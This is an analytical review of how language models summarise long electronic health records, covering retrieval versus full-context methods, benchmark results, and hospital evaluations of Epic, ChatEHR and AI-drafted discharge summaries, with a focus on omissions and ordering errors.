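The simplest way to fit a long record into a model's context is to cut it by a fixed rule, usually by keeping the most recent notes that fit. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) reports that many clinical systems do this. The cut removes old facts regardless of their importance, such as the scan that first showed a tumour or the reason a doctor chose one drug over another. The only old facts that remain are those someone copied forward into a more recent note.

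Retrieval selects text by content instead of date. Software divides the record into short passages and converts each passage, along with a query, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The model receives only the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's, so the query limits what it can summarise. For one task, Myers and colleagues used the query "What antibiotics is the patient taking?", which will not bring up a lung nodule. A summary often has to include a fact that nobody thought to ask about, and a general query such as "key events and treatments" may not resemble the one line that records it.

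Even a precise query can return the wrong passages. *MedBeads* (2026), a proposal for reorganising patient records, points out that a retracted diagnosis still closely matches a query about that diagnosis. A search for a drug may also miss a laboratory result that makes the drug unsafe if the result does not name the drug.

Repeated text can also crowd out a fact recorded once. Sahoo, Bharti and Sasidharan (2026), in *Temporal Evidence Allocation For Longitudinal Clinical Retrieval*, tried to reduce this problem in the records of 20 cancer patients. They asked GPT-5 to date up to 11 milestones for each patient, such as the start of each treatment. GPT-5 filled in 39% of the dates when the software retrieved the 50 entries that best matched each of 13 queries, and 54% when it retrieved up to 15 entries from every three-month window. But the second method supplied about ten times as many entries,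 and in a five-patient pilot with equal amounts, spreading the selection over more periods did not reliably produce more dates. Nobody checked the dates against an expert's timeline, so some could be wrong.

Giving a model the whole record avoids leaving out facts beforehand, but the model can still overlook them. Models often use information in the middle of a long input less reliably than information near the beginning or end. They also have to distinguish old statements from current ones without help.

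Myers and colleagues compared these approaches on three tasks, each with 200 stays. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o4-mini, one of three models they tested. The 60 retrieved passages come to about 8,000 tokens, and most stays fit entirely within 128,000 tokens. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. For antibiotics, the score is the number of days covered by both the model's dates and a specialist's, divided by the number covered by either.

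| Task | Latest 8,000 tokens | 60 retrieved passages | Latest 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the scans (F1) | 22.2 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Date the antibiotics (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| List the key diagnoses (F1) | 41.4 | 39.8 | 41.3 |

Retrieval did very well at finding scans, because they are spread across the stay and the query named the types of scan. Listing the key diagnoses is the closest of the three tasks to summarising, because the model has to judge what mattered. On that task, retrieval did no better than using the latest notes, and giving the model sixteen times as much text did not help either. Myers and colleagues suspect that the task or its scoring limited all the methods, since doctors differ about which diagnoses to list.

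Giving the models more text sometimes made the antibiotic dates less accurate. Raising the context limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.61 for o4-mini and from 0.54 to 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini, while DeepSeek-R1's barely changed. Better text selection cannot help with the 22.4% of examined drugs for which the notes lacked the information needed to reproduce the specialist's entry, most often because the patient had come from another hospital.

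### Summarising a stay as it unfolds

Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models with Temporal Reasoning for Longitudinal Clinical Summarization and Prediction*, tested whether models can follow a patient over several days. They use "temporal reasoning" to mean linking a finding to the action it led to. In their example, abnormal blood pressure and a raised white cell count prompt a chest CT, which shows a tear in the wall of the aorta, and doctors then put the patient on a ventilator.

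Two tasks used intensive care stays of more than three days from MIMIC-III. In one, models wrote the diagnosis, hospital course and instructions of a discharge summary, and in the other, the assessment and plan of each day's progress note. Kruse and colleagues turned test results and drug records into sentences, put them in time order and removed repeated entries. A third task used EHRShot, a Stanford dataset of coded records without notes, to predict whether patients would receive any of six diagnoses within a year.

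The five models were small or medium-sized open models because the data agreements prohibited closed ones. Mistral-7B and Llama 2 could take inputs of about 4,000 tokens, and Llama 3 about 8,000. Qwen2.5-7B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 could take 128,000.

The inputs were much shorter than those used by Myers and colleagues. For the discharge summaries, the models received only the last 24 hours of data (about 500 tokens on average) or the last 48 hours (about 1,940). They had to describe a stay of several days from its final day or two, which alone would cause many omissions. The hospital courses written by Mistral had a ROUGE-L of only 12.3 out of 100.

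The daily plans are a better test of the effect of context because the researchers varied how many earlier progress notes the models received. Inputs with all the earlier notes reached nearly 10,000 tokens by the fourth day. The table gives ROUGE-L scores against the doctor's own text.

| Model | No earlier notes | Previous day's note | All earlier notes | All earlier notes, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
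| Mistral-7B | 17.7 | 26.1 | 23.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.6 | 33.2 | 32.4 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.2 | 20.7 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 16.2 | 21.8 | 21.1 | Not tested |

Including the previous day's note raised every model's score, but adding the rest of the notes either barely changed the scores or lowered them. Some of the gain from the previous day's note may come from copied text, since a model that repeats yesterday's plan will match whatever the doctor pasted from it, even where the patient's condition has changed.

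A longer context window let a model accept more text but did not make it much better at using that text. Across the tasks, Qwen's scores rose slightly with input length, while those of the two models with 4,000-token windows fell. But Llama 3, with a far smaller window than Qwen, wrote the plans closest to the doctors'. Scores also fell when a model had generated the earlier notes, probably because its mistakes carried over from one day to the next.

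Retrieval raised the discharge summary scores of three of the four models tested with it, by 1.6 to 4.1 points, and lowered Mistral's by 1.2. For the daily plans, it raised Mistral's and Qwen's scores but lowered Llama 3's by a third. An LLM judge (a language model prompted to score the texts) rated the thoroughness of Qwen's plans at 2.66 out of 5 without retrieval and 3.46 with it. For the discharge summaries, thoroughness was very low both without retrieval (1.42) and with it (1.52). A search limited to a day or two of data cannot recover what happened earlier in the stay.

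The researchers also tried step-by-step prompting, in which the model first listed the important events with their times and then wrote from that list and the original data. This did not improve the scores, and Mistral's score for hospital courses fell from 12.3 to 10.0. A list of events can help a reader check the model's work, but events the model does not recognise as important will be missing from the list too.

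In the prediction task, Qwen was right about celiac disease for 96.05% of patients but identified none of those who developed it. Answering "no" for everyone would have been right for 96.54%.

Models scored slightly better when Kruse and colleagues shuffled the test results and vital signs than when they kept them in chronological order. The researchers suggest that patients change little in the last day before discharge. If so, the test could not show whether the models use the order of events.

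An emergency physician who reviewed ten pairs of Qwen's discharge summaries found that, with or without retrieval, Qwen often prioritised less relevant diagnoses and failed to drop outdated or disproven ones. One physician's review of ten pairs cannot establish how common the problem is. Word overlap does not measure this kind of error, because a disproven diagnosis is a real phrase from the record, reported as if it were still true.

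### An ordering error, step by step

In an invented example of how such an error arises, a man with diabetes develops a urinary infection in hospital. Co-trimoxazole and ciprofloxacin are both antibiotics.

| Day | Note | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Progress note | Urinary infection. Start co-trimoxazole. |
| 3 | Progress note | Medicines: co-trimoxazole, metformin. Fever settling. |
| 4 | Nursing note | Hives and swollen lip after morning dose. Doctor stopped it, changed to ciprofloxacin. |
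| 5 | Progress note | Medicines: co-trimoxazole, metformin. No fever, continue antibiotic. |
| 6 | Progress note | Medicines: co-trimoxazole, metformin. Home tomorrow, finish antibiotic course. |

The doctor copied the list of medicines from day 3 into the notes for days 5 and 6. A correct summary would say that the patient took co-trimoxazole from day 2 to day 4, had a suspected allergic reaction and changed to ciprofloxacin.

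If the model receives only the last two notes, it will list co-trimoxazole as current, and nothing in its input contradicts that. Retrieval with the query about current antibiotics would probably rank the three lists and the note from day 2 above the nurse's note, which starts by describing hives and a swollen lip. If only four passages fit, the model's input would then leave out the reaction.

A model with the whole record can still choose the wrong fact from it. If it relies on the newest statement, it will use the list from day 6. To get the order right, it has to recognise that the nurse recorded a change on day 4, while the later lists only repeat the words of day 3. It also has to check for a later note recording that the drug was restarted. There is none, so the summary should use the day 4 change. A doctor might have restarted the drug without writing it down, and the hospital's log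 of doses given would show whether that happened.

This error is easy to miss in a review because someone who checks "current antibiotic: co-trimoxazole" against the source will find it in the latest note and mark it as supported. The false statement also makes it harder to notice that the summary omits the reaction and the new drug. A family doctor who relies on the summary could later prescribe co-trimoxazole again.

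The scoring method of Myers and colleagues would catch part of the error. The model reports five days of co-trimoxazole instead of three, which gives an overlap of 0.6, and misses ciprofloxacin, which scores 0, so the average is 0.3. The score does not account for the reaction, which is the fact most likely to matter later.

Explicit rules can prevent some ordering errors. Sahoo and colleagues added ten rules about the usual order of cancer milestones to GPT-5's prompt. Given the same retrieved evidence, GPT-5 put 1% of milestone pairs in the wrong order with the rules and 8% without them. These rules only make the output follow an expected sequence, so they would not catch an out-of-date medication list. That would need a rule such as "a stopped drug stays stopped until a note records that it was restarted".

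### Tests of newer models in 2026

Newer models still omit facts from long records, though they invent very little. Cahoon and colleagues built a test called BRIE from the notes of 68 Stanford patients, who had a median of 400 notes each. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated questions that a doctor might ask when admitting the patient, with answers drawn from earlier notes. Physicians checked them, and the final set has 508 questions. An LLM judge measured fact recall, the share of the reference answer's facts that a model's answer included.

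Given as many recent notes as would fit, Claude Opus 4.7 had a recall of 0.78, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.73 and GPT-5.4 0.72. In a sample of 50 answers from different models and methods, the record supported 99.2% of the statements.

Recall was lower when the answer required facts from several encounters. It fell by 0.12 when the model was given recent notes, by 0.13 with retrieval by similarity and by 0.20 when the model ran its own keyword searches. When the oldest needed fact was more than 180,000 tokens back, recall fell by 0.16 with recent notes but did not fall significantly with retrieval. Across all questions, retrieval by similarity did as well as or better than recent notes and used 69% fewer tokens.

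In some of the examples, models made errors in the order and separation of events. When asked about a patient's latest urinary infection, Claude Opus 4.7 confused separate admissions and left out the bacterium and the drugs that would work against it. When asked about a patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported alcohol-related episodes in December 2020 and May 2022 but omitted admissions in June and August 2022, when the patient's lipase level was normal. Lipase is an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis. A doctor reading that answer could too readily take new stomach pain for another attack.

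Some of the missing facts reflect disagreement about what a question was asking for. When Cahoon and colleagues scored answers to 87 questions against whichever of several valid reference answers fitted best, average recall rose by 0.12. The test also weights every fact equally, so it does not show how many omissions were dangerous. But it is easier than summarising in one respect, because a doctor who asks about pancreatitis has already decided that it matters, while a model writing a summary has to decide that for itself.

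*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect of distance in four much smaller models. The study used synthetic conversations based on hospital records, with an average of about 30 admissions per patient. With only recent admissions in its input, Qwen3-8B answered 84% of questions correctly when the evidence was at most two admissions back, and 36% when it was 21 or more back. With a mix of retrieved passages and extracted facts, accuracy for the most distant evidence was 61%.

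The models were worse at recognising that the record did not support a question's premise. On average, the four models recognised this for 15% of such questions when given the full history, and for 34% with the best retrieval method. A summary template with a heading for why a drug was stopped could cause the same problem, because a model may supply a reason that nobody recorded.

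## Chart summaries inside the electronic health record

Many clinicians now get chart summaries from a feature built into their hospital's record software. The software usually determines which notes go to the model, which model summarises them and what instructions it receives. These choices affect what the summary omits, and the clinician reading it may not know what they were.

Epic, the leading US vendor of record software, reports that clinicians use its summary feature, Insights, more than 16 million times a month. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*, that is nearly three times the figure for November 2025, and 85% of Epic's customers use some of its generative AI. These figures come from Epic and do not show whether clinicians relied on the summaries. The evaluations from San Diego, Stanford and New York cover about 2,100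 summaries in total, less than 1% of one day's reported use.

The products also change faster than researchers can evaluate them. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Ochsner Health in Louisiana became the first to use a new Epic tool that gathers information from the record for clinic visits. A few weeks later, *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) described how leaders at five health systems reacted to a new connection between Epic and ChatGPT for Healthcare.

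### What ten physicians in San Diego reported

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, published in January 2026, gives the most detailed account of what users find missing from chart summaries. In August and September 2024, six emergency physicians and four primary care physicians at UC San Diego Health tried an early version of Epic's tool on recent patient records, before the hospital put it into use.

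Epic required physicians to rate each summary as positive or negative, and they gave 133 positive and 75 negative ratings. They also left optional comments on 147 of the 208 summaries. Two physicians trained in informatics then coded each comment by the strengths and weaknesses it described. They could give a comment more than one code, and assigned 221 codes in total.

| Code | Count | Example |
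|---|---|---|
| Accurate or relevant | 71 | Praise for the summary of a complex patient |
| Missing information | 46 | Tests before a possible kidney transplant |
| Token limit or other technical limit | 27 | Room for only two notes |
| Formatting | 23 | A long list of medicines written as prose |
| Confusing information | 20 | A jump from migraines to a routine women's health visit |
| Irrelevant information | 17 | Bunions and chickenpox in a summary about a colonoscopy |
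| Too long | 6 | Five sentences where two would have done |
| Hallucination or error | 5 | The wrong severity for a heart valve disease |
| Slow, repetitive or biased | 6 | A 35-second wait |

Physicians complained about missing information nine times as often as about hallucinations or errors.

In one of the five errors, the summary misstated the severity of a patient's aortic stenosis. According to the physician's comment, the cardiology note called the stenosis "severe" and the summary called it "moderate". The article's discussion reverses the two words, but the comment is the original record. Severe aortic stenosis often leads doctors to consider replacing the valve, so a summary that understates it could delay treatment. The physician added that a progress note had reviewed earlier heart ultrasounds, which the summary did not mention. "Moderate" may have come from one of those older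 reports. If so, the model made an ordering error like the one with the out-of-date medication list, but the comment is too short to confirm this.

### Two causes of omission

Some facts were missing because the model never received the notes that contained them. The tool could handle 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words, including the summary itself. The median emergency patient's chart in 2022 was almost ten times as long. The tool also drew only on hospital discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and clinic physicians' notes, which excluded everything nurses had written.

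Other facts were missing although the model had read them. In the clearest example, a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, which the physician pointed out was mentioned in one of the summarised notes. An emergency doctor would want to know about the assessment, since a blood transfusion can make it harder to find a matching kidney later. The San Diego researchers say that users often described such omissions.

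A longer context window or a better choice of notes addresses only the first cause. The second requires better instructions or a model with better judgement.

The counts do not show how common each cause was, because a physician who noticed a missing diagnosis did not always know whether the note containing it had fitted within the limit. Some of the 46 complaints about missing information may therefore have had the same cause as the 27 about technical limits.

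Epic's tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which was already well behind the best models when the physicians tested it. The San Diego researchers point out that GPT-5.1 accepts 400,000 tokens, so the complaint about room for only two notes is largely out of date. Newer models are less likely to have eliminated omissions from text they have read. In the Stanford test of questions about long records, the best of the 2026 models still left out about a fifth of the facts in the reference answers.

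### One prompt for every reader

The tool used the same fixed prompt for every user at every site. The San Diego researchers think this contributed to the omissions, because emergency and primary care physicians look for different things in a chart. They recommend separate prompts for different departments and uses.

Complaints about irrelevant content and complaints about missing content both arise because readers need different information. One physician reading about a patient's colonoscopy did not want to see allergic rhinitis, bunions, chickenpox and infertility, but a family doctor meeting the same patient for the first time might want most of that list. In a short summary, each item a reader does not need also takes up space that could have gone to something else.

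In the comment coded as bias, a physician asked whether the model tends to overlook symptoms that bother women. The summary had left out premenstrual dysphoric disorder, which causes severe mood symptoms before menstruation, although doctors had changed the patient's medication because of it. Bias is possible, but a model with no instructions about what to keep could also have dropped the condition for other reasons. Researchers would have to compare omissions across many patients of both sexes to tell the difference.

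*Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments* (Lin, 2026), a physician's notes from a talk at Epic's annual customer meeting, describes uneven results from chart summaries at Hartford. Use in outpatient clinics dropped quickly, while hospital staff were very happy with the tool because it drafted exactly the hospital course they wanted. These are brief notes on one organisation's presentation, but they fit the San Diego researchers' argument. A doctor writing a hospital course has a defined task, and the feature produces that document, whereas a clinic doctor may open the chart for many different reasons.

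Clinicians in the same specialty can also want different summary formats. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, GPT-4o wrote patient histories from outside records received as PDFs, and adapting the output to each clinician's preferred format added to the work. The summaries lacked thoroughness in 45% of cases, and clinicians had to correct errors in 40%. The pilot did not show that the tool reduced their mental workload.

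### What voluntary comments can show

User comments are good evidence that a type of problem exists, but poor evidence of how often it happens. The transplant example alone proves that the tool could leave out an important fact it had been given.

Omissions were counted only if a physician noticed them and chose to write about them, so the true number was probably higher than 46. Hallucinations can also go unnoticed, but less easily, so the nine-to-one ratio of omissions to hallucinations may well be too low.

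With only ten physicians, a few who commented often could have shaped the totals, as the researchers acknowledge. The two reviewers agreed fairly well when coding what the comments meant (kappa = 0.64), but that does not show that the physicians were right about the summaries.

The comments were still more informative than the ratings that Epic required. Some physicians rated a summary positively and then described a problem with it in the comments. A hospital that monitored only the ratings would have missed those problems.

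### A tool that can reach the whole record

Stanford built its own system, ChatEHR, partly to remove the limits on what a model can read. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a chat window inside the record. The user chooses the kinds of data and the period, then types a question or request. If the selected record is too long for the model, the software splits it, sends the parts to the model separately and combines the responses. It can handle records of up to 20 million tokens. About two-thirds of queries involved more than 120,000 tokens, at least 14 times the limit of the tool tested in San Diego.

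Reading more of the record can make a large difference. A pathologist had run almost 70 stains on a lymph node biopsy and still could not identify the type of cancer. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another institution in the patient's record, which led to a definite answer. A summary of the last few local notes would probably have missed it. More than half of all ChatEHR sessions drew on records from other institutions.

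The model's input may still lack a fact because the user chose too short a period or too few types of data. Only a third of sessions included every type. Splitting a long record could also cause omissions, since the model may discard a detail in one part that matters only in light of another part.

Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians on September 9, 2025, and 1,075 had completed the training and become routine users by the time of the paper. About 30% of the requests were for summaries. The researchers estimated how many unsupported statements these summaries contained, during the pilot and again after the launch.

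| | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with no more than one unsupported statement | 44% | 50% |

Software checked these summaries, and clinicians did not review them one by one. The software split each summary and the patient's record into overlapping passages of 500 characters. For each summary passage, it retrieved up to 200 passages from the record that were closest in meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether those passages supported every clinically relevant fact. Finally, a model sorted the unsupported statements into inaccuracies, which contradict the record or misstate how certain something is, and hallucinations, which correspond to nothing in the record.

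This method can make errors in both directions. A true statement would count as a hallucination if the supporting passage was not among the 200 retrieved. A reasonable inference would also count as one, because Gemini was instructed to reject anything that needed outside knowledge. An out-of-date statement could pass as correct if clinicians had copied it forward, as with the co-trimoxazole entry in the earlier example.

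The unsupported statements were unevenly spread, and a minority of summaries must have contained many of them. The average was 2.33 per summary, and 50% of summaries had no more than one, compared with about 32% if the statements had fallen at random. Shah and colleagues reviewed some of the errors by hand and found that most involved the order of events, numbers such as test results, who had done something, or the overall purpose of a patient's care. One summary confused tests for a lung problem with tests for a heart problem.

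The estimates do not include omissions, because the check only tests whether statements in the summary appear in the record. A summary of one correct sentence would get a perfect score. Counting omissions would require a list of the facts that each user wanted. In a separate Stanford pilot of drafted hospital courses, raters found omissions in 25 of 100 summaries and hallucinations in 2, according to TechTarget.

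Users' ratings of ChatEHR are the closest thing to evidence on whether its summaries contained what people needed, but only about 5% of users gave any. Among the five most common tasks, summarising a patient's history had the lowest share of positive ratings (72.6%), and identifying what was preventing a patient's discharge had the highest (95.6%). When users asked a question, 77.3% of their ratings were positive, compared with 67.3% when they asked for a summary. This may be partly because a question specifies what the reader wants.

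Users can also do this when they request a summary, as in one example from the paper, "Summarize chart especially related to back pain or right lower leg pain". They can supply information that a fixed prompt cannot contain, but only for problems they already have in mind.

Two earlier Stanford pilots with fixed prompts had very different results. In an ear, nose and throat clinic, a model summarised a year of notes for 29 patients before their appointments, and two-thirds of the summaries were usable. In the other, a model drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses from charted measurements, medications and test results, and one-eighth were usable. The pilots show that success with one group of clinicians is a poor guide to success with another, but they don't show whether the readers, the tasks or the data mattered most, because all three differed.

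### How much of the chart the tool used at Mount Sinai

Even when a model has a long context window, the record software may not fill it. In a preprint posted in August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated IP Insights, Epic's summary for hospital inpatients, across the seven hospitals of the Mount Sinai health system in New York. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a blog post about the preprint, the researchers examined 706 summaries from 445 encounters, and the tool used an average of 5.8% of the patient's available notes.

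Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, but a few recent notes can hold much of what came before, because about half of the text in the Penn Medicine records repeated earlier text. However, in the Columbia study of hospital courses, even the most informative tenth of the notes held just over half of the concepts in the clinician's summary. If Mount Sinai's charts were similar, even the best choice of 5.8% of the notes would have left out many of the facts a doctor would include. The comparison is rough, because the Columbia study excluded nurses' notes and several other types.

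To measure accuracy, Bodanki and colleagues built software that split each summary into single-fact statements and flagged hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five others, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 statements. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements, or about seven of the 60 statements in an average summary.

The software's own errors matter at this scale. It had a 3.05% disagreement rate in testing, which amounts to nine statements, while a rate of 11.79% implies about 35 flagged ones. The true rate would be nearer 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms, and nearer 15% if all were missed hallucinations. Five summaries are also too few to show how the software performs on unusual patients.

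Mount Sinai's result looks much worse than ChatEHR's 2.33 unsupported statements per summary, but the two teams divided and checked the text differently, and Mount Sinai's summaries may have been longer.

Regenerating a summary often changed its meaning. The tool generated 385 summaries twice, and the two versions had identical wording in 32.7% of pairs and the same meaning in 37.9%. If the chart had not changed in between, one version in most pairs contained a fact that the other lacked or stated differently, so whether a doctor sees a given fact may depend partly on chance. A hospital could easily look for omissions by generating several summaries and comparing them, but this would not reveal a fact that every version left out.

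In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification, and 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient.

### Answering questions with and without a summary

An incomplete summary can still help if doctors know when to open the chart. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight physicians from two Boston hospitals, Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's. Each physician answered 19 questions about each of the same eight patients with heart failure, such as whether the patient had had a heart ultrasound in the past six months. The physicians alternated between using the chart alone and using the chart with a summary. Two members of the research team had worked out the correct answers in advance, without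 a time limit.

The Boston summaries had a defined purpose, unlike those from Epic's tool in San Diego. The researchers listed what a doctor needs to know when admitting a patient with heart failure, such as past heart procedures, important test results and doses of diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid). GPT-4o searched each selected note for every item. A second prompt then produced a summary of the results that included any contradictions between notes and ended with a list of the source notes.

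A list like this specifies which facts the model must include, but it also excludes everything else. A heart failure summary would probably omit a lung nodule. The model also received only the latest discharge summary, admission note, clinic note and ultrasound report.

| Average per chart | Chart and summary | Chart alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.7% | 88.1% |
| Time | 9.45 minutes | 10.30 minutes |

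Neither difference was statistically significant. The study was small, and the spread of its results suggests that the true effect on time could be anywhere from almost three minutes saved to about one minute lost. By the same rough calculation, access to a summary could have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, or one question in 19, without the study detecting it.

The abstract reports a more favourable comparison, 88.0% correct with summaries and 86.4% without, but it groups the answers by the source that the physician relied on. Physicians with a summary could choose when to trust it, and may have done so more often on the easier questions. The table compares the conditions that the researchers assigned, so its figures are better evidence of the summaries' effect.

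The same problem affects the finding that physicians who used the summary for more questions finished faster. An easy chart could make a physician both faster and more willing to trust the summary. The physicians also got faster with practice, averaging 12.50 minutes for their first patient and 8.57 for their last. Seven of the eight nevertheless said that the summaries would save them time.

The physicians relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions. They did so for 82.7% of questions about past heart procedures, but for only 27.6% of questions about whether the patient had a reason not to take ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs. Verma and colleagues suggest that doctors find it easier to confirm a fact in a summary than to trust that a fact missing from the summary is also missing from the record.

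This caution was sensible, but it reduces the time a summary can save. Checking that something is absent means searching the whole chart, which is the work the summary was supposed to replace. These physicians also had a list of 19 questions, so they knew what to check, but doctors on an ordinary shift don't have such a list.

The physicians got about one question in eight wrong even with the full chart and no summary, so a hospital should compare a summary tool with that error rate rather than with perfection.

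A larger trial may show whether the tools make clinicians' work easier. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* is a randomised trial of Epic's outpatient summary with 284 clinicians, half of whom get the tool for 90 days. It was still in progress in April 2026 and had posted no results. Its main outcome is how demanding the clinicians say their work is. Other outcomes are time spent in the record, job satisfaction, ease of use and patients' experience. None of the listed outcomes counts errors or missing facts, so even if clinicians feel less burdened, the trial may not show whether the summaries are accurate or complete.

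## Discharge summaries drafted by AI compared with doctors' own

A doctor using a tool such as ChatEHR can check a doubtful answer against the chart, but a family doctor often has only the discharge summary, so a fact missing from it may never reach the people who look after the patient next. Several hospitals have had a model write the hospital course and compared it with their own doctors' version, with conflicting results. Reviewers in the Dutch city of Groningen found the AI drafts less complete than the doctors' versions. Reviewers in New York found them more complete but less accurate, and reviewers in London preferred the AI drafts by a wide margin.

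### Equal totals in Groningen

Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 pairs of summaries from an academic hospital with about 1,300 beds. The hospital discharged 1,065 patients in one week of April 2025, and doctors had finished letters for 300 of them. The team excluded eight of those 300, six because the software had failed to produce a draft.

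Epic's drafting tool, running GPT-4o, wrote the AI letter in each pair from the clinical notes, the problem list and coded events. It had access to test results, scans and vital signs only where a clinician had mentioned them in a note. All 16 departments used the same vendor prompt, which included an instruction to leave out routine details. Nobody edited the drafts. Two clinicians from a group of four juniors and four seniors rated each pair without knowing which letter was AI-written.

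| | AI drafts | Doctors' letters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness (median, 1 to 5) | 4.50 | 5.00 | Significant |
| Correctness (median, 1 to 5) | 5.00 | 5.00 | Not significant |
| Conciseness (median, 1 to 5) | 5.00 | 4.50 | Significant |
| Total (median, 3 to 15) | 14.00 | 14.00 | Not significant |
| Trusted by both reviewers | 85.3% | 95.5% | |

The total is the sum of the three ratings, so a letter rated 4 for completeness and 5 for the other two gets the same 14 as a letter rated 4 for conciseness and 5 for the other two. But a wordy letter only takes the family doctor an extra minute to read, whereas one without the treatment plan forces them to phone the hospital or guess.

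Length probably explains both differences. The drafts averaged 124 words, compared with 204 for the doctors' letters. The drafts also varied much less, from 68 to 176 words, while the doctors' letters ranged from 40 to 966. The drafts therefore probably left out the most about complicated stays, which take more words to explain.

Twenty drafts (6.8%) scored 2 or lower for completeness. Ten of them lacked the clinical course, nine the management plan, seven some of the diagnostic tests, five the diagnosis, five the treatment and five the medicines. These are the main contents of a discharge summary, whereas many of the omissions in the San Francisco emergency summaries were side findings such as a heart murmur.

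Reviewers trusted the AI drafts less than the doctors' letters, a gap that does not appear in the totals. Both reviewers distrusted nine drafts and none of the letters, and another 34 drafts and 13 letters were distrusted by one reviewer. Missing content may not explain all of this, since reviewers distrusted more than twice as many drafts as they scored very low on completeness. Mehri and colleagues point out that clinicians may recognise a model's style even when nobody tells them who wrote the text, as they usually did in an earlier study by the same group.

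The reviewers did not have the patients' records, so they checked each letter mainly against the other. They could notice that the model had dropped a lung nodule if the doctor had mentioned it, but not if both had left it out. They reported no hallucinations, but a plausible detail invented by the model would have looked like something the doctor had omitted. The reviewers agreed least on how complete the model's drafts were, with a score of 0.74 on Gwet's AC2, a relative of kappa that suits lopsided ratings. Their agreement on the other ratings of completeness, correctness and conciseness ranged from 0.86 to 0.94.

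The drafts' median total scores differed little between departments, ranging from 13.75 in obstetrics and gynaecology to 14.50 in both internal medicine and gastroenterology. Median completeness was 5.0 in orthopaedics and in dentistry, which had only three cases, and between 4.0 and 4.5 elsewhere. Orthopaedic stays often centre on one operation, which may make them easier to cover in 124 words.

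The worst drafts differed more. Mehri and colleagues give a range of 9 to 15 for the total score in neurology and 9.5 to 15 in general surgery. They label these as interquartile ranges, but they are probably the lowest and highest scores, because the lower quartile for all drafts together was 13 and almost every department's lower figure is 12 or less. If so, a low figure may reflect a single bad letter. The department totals also cover only the drafts, so they don't show where the model fell furthest behind the doctors.

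### Editing a draft at NYU Langone

Hospitals do not normally send out a model's draft unedited. Clinicians in Groningen who now use the tool in daily work must review and edit its text. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) simulated this step with an earlier version of Epic's tool at NYU Langone Health in New York, in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*.

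The study used 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. Ten residents edited both the AI draft and the hospital course from the patient's record, in random order and without knowing which was which. They had 10 minutes to read the chart and 3 minutes to improve each text towards the hospital's "4Cs" standard: complete, concise, cohesive and confabulation-free. "Confabulation" meant any statement that was invented or wrong.

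| Average per summary | AI drafts | Doctors' versions |
|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |
| Share of the text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters changed | 617 | 782 (not significantly different) |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |

The share edited is the number of character changes divided by the length of the original or edited text, whichever is longer. A longer draft therefore gets a lower share for the same number of changes, and the difference in the number of changes was not significant. Residents added much less to the AI drafts, a clearer result that suggests those drafts had fewer gaps.

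Eight senior hospital doctors then compared the edited pairs. Two of them judged each pair after spending 10 minutes with the chart. On a scale from −10 to 10, where positive scores favour the AI version, the average score was 3.00 for completeness and −0.98 for freedom from confabulation. The reviewers saw no difference in errors in 129 of 200 judgements. They found the doctor's version freer of errors in 52, mostly by a slight margin, and the AI version freer of errors in 19.

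The senior doctors traced many of the errors to awkward wording and to events in the wrong order. The software made such mistakes likely because it produced the final draft by summarising summaries. GPT-3.5 summarised each note, and GPT-4 combined those summaries into one for each day and then into a list of changes from one day to the next. Small and colleagues say this process often put events in the wrong order and that models with longer context windows no longer need it.

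### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly, and so to miss errors one would otherwise catch. Small told Becker's Hospital Review, in *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. The worry at NYU Langone was that residents had found fluent drafts persuasive and let mistakes through.

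Small and colleagues list automation bias as one possible cause, along with the model's training, the way the software processed the notes, the prompt and the study design, but the study does not establish that automation bias occurred. The senior doctors rated the texts only after editing, so nobody knows how many errors each version contained before it. If the AI drafts began with more errors, equally careful editing would still have left more behind. The residents also had not been told which text came from a model, so if they trusted the drafts too much, it may have been more because the drafts were well written than because a machine produced them.

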